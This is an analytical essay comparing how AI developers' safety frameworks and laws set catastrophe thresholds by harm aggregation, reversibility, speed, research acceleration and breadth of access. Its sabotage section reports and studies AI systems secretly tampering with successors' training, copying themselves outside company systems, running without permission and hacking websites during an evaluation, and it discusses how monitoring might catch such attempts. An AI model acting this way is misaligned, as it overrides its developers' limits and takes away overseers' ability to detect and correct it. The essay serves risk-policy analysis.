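SB 53 and the RAISE Act are close to Scanlon on injuries and to Norcross on money. An injury that isn't serious never counts towards the cut-off, no matter how many people suffer it. But if one incident took just over $100 each from 10 million people, the losses would exceed $1 billion, and the incident could count as a catastrophe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the same split between grave injuries and total economic damage, although its definition of severe harm doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. The EU's definition of systemic risk is nearer to Norcross, since an effect on society as a whole can consist of slight effects on many people. The EU's ban on manipulative techniques is nearer to Scanlon, because the harm has to be significant.

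Scanlon's view doesn't justify the single-incident clause, though. Each of the 800 suicides in the example is a grave harm, and someone can add up deaths while refusing to add up headaches. The law leaves these deaths out because they are spread across separate incidents.

A defender of the clause could reply that, in advance, each of the 800 million users faces an added risk of only one in a million, which looks like a slight harm. By that reasoning the novel pathogen is an even smaller concern, because it adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, or about one in eight million for each person alive. Few people would conclude that developers can ignore the pathogen.

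### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Small harms may also make one another worse, whereas the argument so far has treated them as separate and simply added them up. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative one builds up from smaller disruptions, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic shocks. Each disruption is survivable, but together they weaken institutions until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse of society.

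In an election, harms may not add up evenly. If the winning margin would have been 50,000 votes, a campaign that narrows it by 40,000 doesn't change who wins. If a second campaign narrows it by another 20,000, the two together change the government for everyone in the country. A regulator who examined either campaign alone would find very little harm.

Kasirzadeh's distinction is open to several objections. Societies repair damage, so a long series of disruptions need not lead to collapse. If voters become more sceptical after each wave of propaganda, the tenth campaign may do less harm than the first. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because nobody knows where the breaking point lies and almost any social problem could be a step towards it. Finally, the two types can be hard to tell apart, since an accumulative catastrophe may end in a sudden collapse that an observer could equally call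 decisive.

The objection about repair seems the strongest, but it depends on rates that researchers could try to measure. For example, they could track whether trust in elections recovers between campaigns, or whether losses to fraud grow each year. The blurred line matters less for thresholds, because a rule based only on the final shock would attribute the harm to whichever model was involved in it and miss the models that did the earlier damage.

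The earlier damage could come from many companies' models, which is a harder problem for developers. Ten firms could each release a model that narrows a 50,000-vote margin by 6,000, and each could truthfully report that its own model had no effect on the result. Only someone with data from all ten could see that the models had together changed the result.

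## Reversibility and speed

A count of the people affected doesn't distinguish reversible harms, such as a manipulated election whose winner voters can later remove, from irreversible ones, such as deaths in an attack. It also doesn't measure how long defenders had to limit the damage, which might be an hour for a cyberattack and months for a propaganda campaign. Several frameworks therefore take account of reversibility or speed, though they seldom specify for whom a harm has to be irreversible or how quickly it has to happen to count as fast.

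### Three levels of reversibility

A harm is reversible for the victim if that person can get back to roughly where they would have been without it, as when a bank refunds stolen savings. Death is never reversible, so a threshold that counts deaths already counts harm that is irreversible for the victim. Adding a separate test for this kind of irreversibility would not distinguish a pandemic from a cyberattack that kills one hospital patient, because both would meet it.

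Harm to an institution or system is reversible if normal operation can resume. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, and a grid operator can replace a burnt-out transformer. Reversibility here is a matter of degree, and an analyst can measure it by the recovery time and the share of the loss that is permanent.

A harm is irreversible for civilisation if humanity as a whole cannot recover from it. Extinction is the obvious case. Another is the lasting collapse that Kasirzadeh describes as the end point of an accumulative catastrophe.

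The same event can be reversible at one level and irreversible at another. A pandemic that kills five million people is irreversible for them, but most hospitals and businesses would recover within some years, and civilisation would survive. A framework that guards against "irreversible harm" without naming a level could be read as including or excluding this pandemic. People can also reverse a harm at one level by moving it to another. When Binance repaid its customers after the October theft, they recovered their money and the company bore the loss.

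Whether a harm counts as reversible can depend on whether a law looks at deaths or at damage to infrastructure. Suppose a cyberattack leaves 20 million people without electricity for three weeks, and 3,000 of them die before engineers restore the supply. A law that covered only irreversible disruption of infrastructure would leave this attack out because the grid was repaired, even though the deaths are permanent. Yet it would cover the permanent loss of a rural line that nobody thought worth rebuilding. Engineers can rebuild almost any power station or pipeline within a few years, so a court that took "irreversible" literally would hardly ever apply such a law. Drafters could avoid the problem with a time limit, for instance by covering any failure that the operator can't repair within three days.

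### Option value

Economists have an argument for weighting irreversible losses more heavily that doesn't assume anyone dislikes risk. Suppose a company can release a model irreversibly, for example by publishing its weights. The release has an 80% chance of doing $10 billion of good and a 20% chance of doing $30 billion of harm. The expected value of releasing now is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or $2 billion, so release looks worthwhile on a simple calculation.

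But suppose a year of testing would reveal whether the model is harmless, and the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth. A company that waits will release the model only if it turns out to be harmless, so it can expect 0.8 × 9, or $7.2 billion, which is $5.2 billion more than it can expect from releasing now. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

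The answer would change if the company could release the model now and withdraw it after a year, limiting any harm to $3 billion. The expected value of releasing now would then be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3, or $7.4 billion, slightly more than the value of waiting. The chance of harm is 20% in both cases, but a delay is justified only when the release is irreversible.

The argument for waiting depends on the company learning something from the year of testing. If it learned nothing, it would face the same gamble with less to gain, and the expected value would fall to $1.2 billion. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, for instance if patients die who would have lived with a drug that the model helped to find.

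Irreversibility can also be double counted. A severity estimate should already include all the years a permanent harm lasts. Option value is an extra consideration for someone who has to decide before the facts are known, but it doesn't justify counting an irreversible death twice.

The argument mainly supports thresholds that trigger action early, on weak evidence, when a mistake would be permanent. OpenAI's policy on biology comes close to this. If a model reaches the Critical level, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, the company halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. One reason it gives is that the threat could cause millions of deaths "with few available societal safeguards".

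### Sabotage and the odds of a catastrophe

In one of its thresholds, Anthropic applies irreversibility to the probability of a catastrophe. The threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity to act alone and deceive. A system meets it if sabotage by that system could plausibly create "irreversibly and substantially higher odds" of a later global catastrophe. At present this mostly means systems used inside AI companies, which might tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence on whether those successors are safe.

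The threshold measures how much the sabotage raises the danger and whether the increase lasts, so sabotage can meet it even if nobody is ever hurt. Suppose sabotage adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If engineers undo it within a month, it has added less than a tenth of a point. If it lasts 50 years, it adds about 39 points, so permanence matters far more here than the size of the yearly increase.

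Anthropic's policy says that irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage. This makes sense for poisoned training data, since a company that knows about the poison can retrain the model. It fits less well when a model copies itself to computers outside the company, because staff might notice within minutes and still have no way to get the copy back.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report separates reversible threats from irreversible ones. For most reversible threats from use inside the company, it argues that a model that did harm would probably try more than once, many of its attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitoring would catch at least one, and staff could then repair the damage. If each attempt had a 10% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one in 30 would be about 96%.

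That reasoning fails when a single success is permanent, because the relevant figure is then the 10%. The Risk Report therefore addresses irreversible threats separately. It considers two routes the most likely, a model that copies itself outside Anthropic's systems and one that keeps running inside them without permission, and concludes that the company would probably stop either before it led to catastrophic harm.

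In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (the blogger thezvi, cited earlier on OpenAI's persuasion decision) finds the argument about irreversible threats unconvincing. He sees no reason to presume that an escape by Anthropic's strongest internal model would not be quite bad, and he doubts that the company would notice in time. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

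Late discovery of that kind most weakens the case on irreversible threats. If Anthropic can undo a threat, finding out months later is embarrassing but still useful. The company did become somewhat more cautious overall. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August report raised the estimated risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

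### Onset time and response time

Onset time, the delay between the start of an attack and the harm, is of little use unless an analyst compares it with the time defenders need to respond.

Suppose malware can reach at most one million people and spreads to 50,000 an hour. If defenders stop it after ten hours, it reaches 500,000. If attackers double the rate, it reaches the full million in the same ten hours. Doubling the rate again adds no victims, because everyone is already affected by the time defenders act. Making an attack faster therefore adds harm only until the attack can reach everyone before defenders stop it. Defenders can offset the first doubling by responding in five hours instead of ten.

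Delay does more damage when a harm grows exponentially, as an epidemic does. If cases double every five days, there will be four times as many after a ten-day delay and 64 times as many after a month.

Onset time also overstates how long defenders have if nobody notices that the attack has started. The hackers who robbed Binance began in June and started emptying its wallets on 29 October, an onset time of more than four months. The exchange didn't know about the attack, so it could hardly use that time. A developer would class this attack as slow if it recorded only the four months, but as very fast if it timed the laundering. The useful figure is the time from the first sign that defenders would recognise to the harm.

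Faster preparation makes attacks more frequent, so an estimate of expected harm already includes it. If AI cuts the time needed to prepare an attack from 30 days to ten, the same criminals can mount about 36 attacks a year instead of 12, although each attack hits its victims no faster than before. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices grew cells about six days sooner with AI. Six days makes little difference to the victims of a biological attack, although it might matter to police trying to find the laboratory.

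Google uses speed and the strength of defences to explain how well developers should protect a model's weights from theft. For manipulation, it cites the "lower velocity" of the harm and the defences society can mount. For cyberattacks, it cites automated defence and society's ability to adapt. For CBRN weapons, by contrast, it says that defences against some of them are difficult to build.

Yet Google recommends the same security level for all three. It keeps the level down for CBRN weapons because the people a model would help most have few resources, so they are unlikely to be able to steal it. This is a fair point about theft, but it means that a reader can't infer from the recommended level how fast or reversible Google thinks a harm is.

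### Instantaneous or irremediable

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lists five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks the capability closely. One is that the outcome be "instantaneous or irremediable", so either speed or irreversibility is enough to meet this criterion. People must feel the severe harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or the harm must be inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

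The four capabilities compared earlier illustrate what such a rule admits. The figures in this table are invented, like the earlier ones. Onset and response times are measured from the launch of the attack, and recovery times are for institutions rather than victims.

| Invented figures | A: known weapon | B: novel pathogen | C: cyberattack | D: manipulation | Order, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
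| Onset time | 2 days | 10 days | 1 hour | 90 days | C, A, B, D |
| Time defenders need to respond | 7 days | 1 year | 2 days | 60 days | – |
| Time the harm runs before the response | 5 days | 355 days | 47 hours | None | B, A, C, D |
| Recovery time | 6 months | 10 years | 3 weeks | 4 years | B, D, A, C |

The cyberattack has the fastest onset but the shortest recovery time, while the novel pathogen has the longest recovery time. Onset time alone is misleading, as the third row shows. The pathogen takes ten days to cause harm, 240 times as long as the cyberattack, but a vaccine takes a year, so the harm continues without a countermeasure for far longer.

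If "instantaneous" means an onset within a day and "irremediable" means a recovery of more than five years, the cyberattack qualifies as instantaneous and the pathogen as irremediable. The known weapon and the manipulation campaign don't qualify, although the campaign affects 20 million people and its effects on institutions last four years. Because a harm has to meet at least one cut-off in full, one that begins after two days and takes four years to repair wouldn't qualify either, even though it comes fairly close to both. A cyberattack that begins within an hour and is over in three weeks would. The manipulation campaign would also qualify if the recovery cut-off were three years, so its exclusion depends on a number that OpenAI's framework doesn't give.

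OpenAI does track known biological weapons, so it must read the fifth criterion more broadly than this. It may count two days as immediate, or it may count deaths as irremediable, which judges reversibility from the victim's point of view. On that second reading, the criterion can't exclude any harm that kills people, including a manipulation campaign that leads to 20 deaths. OpenAI would have to exclude such a campaign on severity instead, since 20 is well below "thousands". The fifth criterion would then matter only for harms to money, politics or institutions, where it is hardest to say what counts as a remedy.

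There is a good case for a criterion of this kind, because a safety team can't watch everything and some harms leave no time for anyone else to act. Courts, journalists, regulators and the company itself can respond to a slower harm, but only if someone notices it. In the table, defenders need 60 days against a manipulation campaign and have 90, so they must recognise it within the first 30. If recognition takes three months, they have no time left to respond, just as with a fast attack.

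### Thresholds for the pace of AI research

Speed can also mean how quickly AI itself improves. The three large developers each have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, and each includes a condition on pace.

| Developer and threshold | Condition on pace | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical level for self-improvement | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time, for several months | Progress in 2024 |
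| Anthropic, automated research | Double the rate of progress, observed or expected | Progress without much help from AI |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Progress "substantially accelerating" | Historical rates |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't base their thresholds for automated AI research on pace alone. OpenAI also counts a superhuman research-scientist agent as Critical. Anthropic's threshold is also met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Google has a separate, higher level for a model that can automate the work of any of its teams that improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google calls for different security at its two levels because it expects the acceleration at the lower level to come from whole systems of models and workflows, which a thief couldn't take by copying one model.

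Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as a year that brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline. In its example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which together give a ninefold "effective scaleup". This kind of progress multiplies from year to year, so two such years would give 9 × 9, and doubling the rate means an 81-fold scaleup in one year, not an 18-fold one. Effective scale normally doubles every 3.8 months, and at the threshold it doubles every 1.9 months.

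By the same conversion, OpenAI's condition of five times the pace would mean a scaleup of about 59,000 times if it lasted a year. The baselines differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that OpenAI's pace test takes effect much later than Anthropic's.

Anthropic warns that doubling its researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. The company also has to find it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling of progress, and the trend has to look likely to produce even greater acceleration. The baseline is also demanding because it includes both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. If extra staff or computing power had already sped up progress, that faster rate could become the baseline.

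### The November 2026 determination

Anthropic came close to this threshold over the summer. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the leading indicators in the August Risk Report pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI, but it also thought its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

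After reviewing the unredacted version, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed what METR calls an early warning threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. In Anthropic's example, 1.97 would mean a 76-fold scaleup instead of an 81-fold one, and no measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two.

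For a companion study covering a later period, METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports the study's finding that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times around that estimate, with AI probably responsible for most of the acceleration. In Anthropic's example, that range would correspond to scaleups of 17-fold to 729-fold, from a modest change to one far beyond the threshold.

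Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic then announced in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November before its initial public offering, that it had met the threshold. The company based the determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner). In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements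 are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

The filing changed quickly in the weeks before. In the first version, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November the company added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the third version, it kept the admission but removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

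Acting on a forecast avoids the delay of waiting for test scores, which show that progress has sped up only after the research that produced them is finished. But nobody outside the company can test the forecast. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't name the future models, give a date or state how much acceleration it expects, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw. Investors can also sue a company for leaving risks out of such a filing, which may have encouraged Anthropic to make the determination sooner.

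Google's acceleration level applies only when AI "has been used" to speed up development and progress has accelerated as a result, so a finding based on expected progress would not qualify. Two companies in the same position could therefore report different results if only one of them counts expected progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, notes that the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon lists both the acceleration and the automation levels as not reached.

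### Pace as a warning

Faster progress can cause harm only indirectly. Whether it does depends on which abilities arrive sooner and whether defences are ready for them.

Suppose a model able to help with the novel pathogen is 36 months away, and a defence that would remove the danger is 24 months away. At the current pace, the defence comes first. If AI progress doubles its speed, the model arrives in 18 months, six months before the defence. In the earlier example the pathogen added 1,000 expected deaths a year, so the acceleration adds about 500 expected deaths. If the model had been 60 months away, the same doubling would add none, because the model would arrive in 30 months, still after the defence. The rate of AI progress is the same in both cases, so it can't be the unit of harm.

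The result also depends on whether AI speeds up the defenders. If it halved their time as well, the defence would be ready in 12 months and the gap would close. AI might well speed up vaccine design that much. It would probably help less with building factories or persuading people to take the vaccine, and these steps may determine how long the defence takes.

When rapid change leads to war or coercion, the harm is the war or coercion, which an analyst can count in deaths or in people who lose their freedom. Some people will object that rapid change is itself harmful, and their objection is strongest in the fields Anthropic's threshold covers, where fast progress could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". If one country's AI grows 81-fold in a year and its rival's grows ninefold, the leader's AI ends the year nine times as large relative to its rival's as it was at the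 start. The rival might attack while it still can, or the leader might use its advantage to coerce others. But an equally fast advance shared by both countries might cause neither war nor coercion.

OpenAI tracks self-improvement partly because it considers the risk "potentially irremediable". It might be impossible to recover if capabilities grew faster than people could oversee them, including if people lost control of the AI system itself. This harm would be irreversible for civilisation as a whole, and speed is one way it could come about. Speed therefore deserves an early threshold, even though it belongs on a different scale from deaths or dollars.

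METR's finding that a company may have crossed the threshold while the risk of catastrophe stayed low makes sense only if the threshold is an early warning rather than a measure of harm. Anthropic gives the same reason for watching AI research first, saying that enough acceleration there could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly. The measures it plans at the threshold also suit an early warning. They include ambitious security research and an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

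If pace is a warning, crossing the threshold for it should change how a company applies its other thresholds. Google partly provides for this. It sets "alert thresholds" below its Critical Capability Levels to flag a model that might reach the level before the next full assessment. It may lower these alert thresholds or test more often if progress is fast enough to make the margin too small.

Suppose a critical level lies at 100 points on some test, models gain ten points every six months, and the company assesses them every six months. An alert at 90 is then enough. If models start gaining twenty points every six months, a model that scores 89 triggers no alert and reaches 109 by the next assessment. The company would have to move the alert to 80 or assess its models every three months, in biology and cybersecurity as well as AI research.

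## Breadth of access: how many people gain the ability

A given pace of AI progress is more dangerous if each new ability reaches a million people than if it reaches a hundred. Breadth of access depends on the skill and resources of the people reached, as well as their number. If a model gives perfect instructions for making a weapon that requires a $5 million laboratory, only people with such a laboratory can use them, even if millions of people can read them.

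A developer controls only part of the breadth of access. Potential access is the number of people who could cause harm with a capability if they could use the model without safeguards. Granted access is who the developer lets use the model, and with which safeguards. The earlier invented comparison used potential access when it counted 20,000 people as newly able to attack with help on a known biological weapon. If the developer let only 300 hospital security staff use the model, hardly any of those 20,000 would get help from it, even though its test scores would be the same.

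### Novices with known weapons, experts with new ones

Most large developers set two thresholds for biological weapons. One covers help that lets people with basic training make known weapons, and the other covers help that lets experts make new ones. The Frontier Model Forum found full agreement only on the first.

| Developer | Novices and known weapons | Experts and new weapons |
|---|---|---|
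| Anthropic | Significant help for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Replaces a scarce specialist for a well-resourced team |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| Microsoft (May 2025) | High for medium-skilled people, Critical for low-skilled people | High for a new threat, Critical for a highly dangerous new one |
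| Google | Uplift for "low to medium resourced actors" | No separate level |

Google defines its attackers by resources rather than skill. Its single level may cover some experts, since a trained biologist with little money could count as a low-resourced actor. But Google has no separate level for a well-funded team designing something new.

Anthropic's expert threshold applies to AI systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to new weapons. Perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists have this expertise. With such a system, a well-resourced team could do everything from designing the agent to testing, formulating and spreading it. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programmes. The equivalent threshold in May 2025 referred to moderately resourced state programmes,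 so the newer wording also covers private groups.

The "hundreds" are the specialists the model would replace, and the number of teams that gain the ability could be much larger. Suppose there are 300 specialists, each able to serve one team, and 2,000 other teams that have the money and the PhDs but no specialist. A model that does the specialist's job raises the number of capable teams from at most 300 to 2,300. That is a large increase, but 2,300 teams is still far fewer than the tens of millions of people with an undergraduate science degree.

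A developer that counts the people who gain the ability will therefore rank the novice threshold as more dangerous, while one that counts deaths will probably rank the expert threshold higher. In the earlier comparison, the known weapon became available to far more people, but the novel pathogen added far more expected deaths. With the same chance of an attack per person, the known weapon would have to reach 1.25 million people, instead of 20,000, to add as many expected deaths as the pathogen.

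OpenAI uses both units without comparing them. It describes the risk at its novice threshold as a greater "likelihood and frequency" of terror attacks, and the risk at its expert threshold as millions of deaths. It rates the novice threshold High and the expert threshold Critical, which in effect ranks them by deaths. Microsoft comes closer to ranking novice and expert help equally, since it also rates help for a low-skilled person with a known weapon as Critical.

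The kind of attacker also affects how well a developer has to guard its model. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers show that individuals and fairly small teams can't misuse or steal the model, which includes precautions against opportunistic theft. For new weapons, it recommends safeguards that would stop well-funded, well-staffed attackers, probably with security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels.

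### The risk-chain model

Biologists and security experts worried about novices long before chatbots. In 2008 one writer imagined a world where "practically anybody with an average IQ" could create new organisms in a garage. But *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) calls it a myth that amateur biology would give terrorists the knowledge and tools they need.

Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson turned this disagreement into a simple model in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). An attacker must pass a chain of steps between intending an attack and releasing an agent, and the chance of passing each step depends on the attacker's power, meaning skill, money and equipment. Weak actors vastly outnumber powerful ones, but Sandberg and Nelson conclude that if an attack happens, a powerful actor is probably responsible. More power improves the chance of passing every step, and these gains multiply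 along the chain, while larger numbers only increase how many attackers start it.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 10,000 novices each have a 10% chance of passing any given step, and 100 experts each have a 50% chance.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes by novices | Expected successes by experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

Experts are five times as likely as novices to pass each step, but novices are 100 times as numerous. An expert is therefore 25 times as likely as a novice to complete two steps and 125 times as likely to complete three, so experts are the likelier source of an attack only when it takes three or more steps. This matches Sandberg and Nelson's second finding, that weaker actors can quickly become the likelier source as the number of steps falls.

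AI could have the same effect without removing any steps. If a model doubled the novices' chance at each of five steps, from 10% to 20%, they would expect 3.2 successes, about as many as the experts. But experts can use the model too, and if it raised their chance at each step from 50% to 60%, they would expect 7.8 successes, still more than the novices.

When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits attackers most. Suppose there is a sixth step, getting materials and a laboratory, which 1% of novices and half of experts pass. The novices' 3.2 expected successes fall to about 0.03, and a developer that tested only the first five steps would greatly overestimate the danger from novices. OpenAI reasons similarly about nuclear weapons, which it studies but does not track as closely as biological ones, partly because an attacker would still need fissile material and specialised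 equipment.

The model estimates who is likely to carry out an attack, but it doesn't yet include how much damage the attack would do. In the two-step case, novices carry out four times as many attacks as experts, but experts would cause more deaths if each of their attacks killed more than four times as many people.

The example assumes that everyone in both groups is willing to attack, but intent and skill may be correlated. With five steps, the experts' lead of 31 to 1 would disappear if only one in 31 experts were willing. That seems quite possible, since an expert usually has a career to lose and colleagues who might notice something odd. Training also takes years, during which an angry person may calm down or turn to something else. A model that shortened those years to weeks could therefore increase the number of people who are both willing and able to attack, even if nobody became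 more violent.

The correlation can also run the other way, because someone determined to cause mass death has a reason to acquire the skill or recruit people who have it. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before any trial. So few biological attacks have succeeded that it is hard to say which effect is stronger. The case for watching experts is strongest when an attack has many hard steps, because their advantage in skill is then large enough to outweigh a big difference in intent.

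### Easy nukes

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes the extreme case, in which an attack has almost no steps. Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to release the energy of the atom, such as passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Anyone could then destroy a city. Bostrom argues that civilisation as we know it would probably not survive, because in any large population a few people would want to do this even if it killed them.

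If a billion people could make such a bomb and one in ten million of them would use it in a given year, there would be 100 explosions a year. If a government somehow kept the method from 99% of those people, there would still be one a year on average. The average would drop to one a century only if the number of people able to make the bomb fell to 100,000. Breadth of access determines how often cities are destroyed, because the rare people with the worst intentions no longer need any skill.

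In this case, counting people and counting deaths give the same answer, and the risk-chain model is no longer reassuring. The argument concerns what would follow if such a technology existed, and does not assume that one does. Its weakness as a guide to policy is that real weapons have so far been much harder to make, and defences may improve as attacks get easier. For example, a vaccine that people could make as quickly as a pathogen would change the result.

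A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level by the second route if someone can connect it to equipment and have it complete the full engineering or synthesis of a dangerous agent without human intervention. This route comes closest to Bostrom's case because the person giving the order would need the equipment but hardly any skill. Either an expert or a novice could use such a model, so this part of the threshold fits neither column of the table of developers' thresholds.

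### One capability, four kinds of access

The risk from a fixed capability can vary greatly with the access a developer grants. Suppose a model raises an attack's chance of success by ten percentage points. Suppose also that, in a given year, one in a million members of the public would attempt the attack, but only one in ten million of the developer's staff or vetted partners would.

| Who can use the model | People | Attempts a year with the model's help | Extra attacks a year |
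|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Vetted partners, without safeguards | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| The public, with safeguards that stop 99% of misuse | 100 million | 1 | 0.1 |
| The public, with the model's weights and no safeguards | 100 million | 100 | 10 |

The extra risk rises a millionfold from the first row to the last, although the model's ability is the same in every row. These invented figures leave out theft and carelessness, which can matter more than misuse by the intended users. A 1% chance each year that criminals stole a partner's account and used it for 20 attempts would add an average of 0.02 attacks a year, 200 times as many as the vetted partners would add.

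Google moved through several of these stages in 2026. In July, it announced a specialised security model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, exclusively for governments and trusted partners, to give defenders a head start and limit misuse (Google DeepMind, 2026). *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced a wider trusted-access scheme, the Fairwind Program, on 2 September. On 30 September, Google unveiled its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, but gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, with paying subscribers next in line (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*).

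Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach" (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). Google also gave the US government early access. The restricted phase was short, and on 13 October Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

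Google could loosen Gemini 4 Argon's safeguards because it restricted the users. The model normally refuses requests that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but vetted defenders can use it without these guardrails (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Defenders need this access because searching for a flaw looks much the same whether the user plans to fix it or exploit it.

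Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets conditions intended to keep this access from spreading. Google favours defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies, and checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. Organisations may give access only to their own security teams, must track how employees use it, and may not share or resell it. They must also use phishing-resistant logins, which is sensible if stolen accounts are more dangerous than dishonest partners.

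The head start for Argon itself was only 13 days. Google says the model found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. A hospital that needs a month to install a fix for such a flaw would still be exposed when the public gained access, and would depend on Argon's refusals to stop criminals from using the model to find the flaw.

Vetting probably works better against novices than against experts. An amateur with no laboratory or employer is easy to turn away, but a malicious scientist may have the right record to pass a background check. This matters more in biology. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes Rosalind Biodefense, a programme the company started in May 2026 to help trusted developers build defences against pandemics. Such a programme has good reasons to admit skilled biologists, who are also the people covered by the expert threshold. It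 would need to monitor what they do with the model as well as check their backgrounds.

### Weights that anyone can download

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw access to it. In June 2026, the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Nobody can withdraw access to a model once its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public, because people can copy them and deleting the original download doesn't delete the copies.

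A developer can try to limit misuse before it publishes a model's weights, for instance by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. Suppose this lowers a new model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%, and the developer's previous model scored 30%.

The removal doubles the share of tasks the model fails, from 10% to 20%, which could matter in a long attack. If an attack required five independent tasks of this kind, the chance of completing all of them would fall from about 59% to 33%. But with the previous model, the chance would be only about 0.2%, so attackers would still gain far more from the new model than they would lose from the removal.

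Removing material from a model's training data has an advantage over teaching the model to refuse, because users have no refusal to switch off. But someone with the weights can still train the model on the missing material. Google warns that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguards trained into a model or deployed with it. OpenAI says its tests should match the access people are expected to have, which for a model with public weights includes retraining it before measuring what it can do. The published model's score is therefore a minimum estimate of what attackers could get from it.

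Public weights don't give everyone equal access. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, although criminals can rent it or pay a company that hosts the model without safeguards. The benefits also spread widely. A small hospital that would never qualify for a trusted-access programme can use an open model to check its own software. Such defensive use may offset a good part of the risk from cyberattacks, because defenders can fix a flaw once they know about it. Wide access offsets less of the risk from pathogens, because the people who could use the model to make one need only a few successes, and most of the public can't make a vaccine.

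### Whether a threshold should include access

The case for including access is that a threshold should follow risk, and risk can differ by a factor of a million between two ways of releasing the same model. A threshold based on ability alone could require the same safeguards for a trial with 20 trusted testers as for a public release, and so slow down the defenders who would benefit most. Google considers access when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, reasoning that small, private deployments may pose much less risk than large or public ones.

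However, the access a developer grants can change much faster than ability. Argon went from a few partners to the general public in 13 days. If Google had stayed under a threshold only because few people had access, it would have needed to make a new decision within two weeks, while customers were waiting. A developer also controls its own access plans, so it could stay under such a threshold by promising a narrow release and then widening it in small steps.

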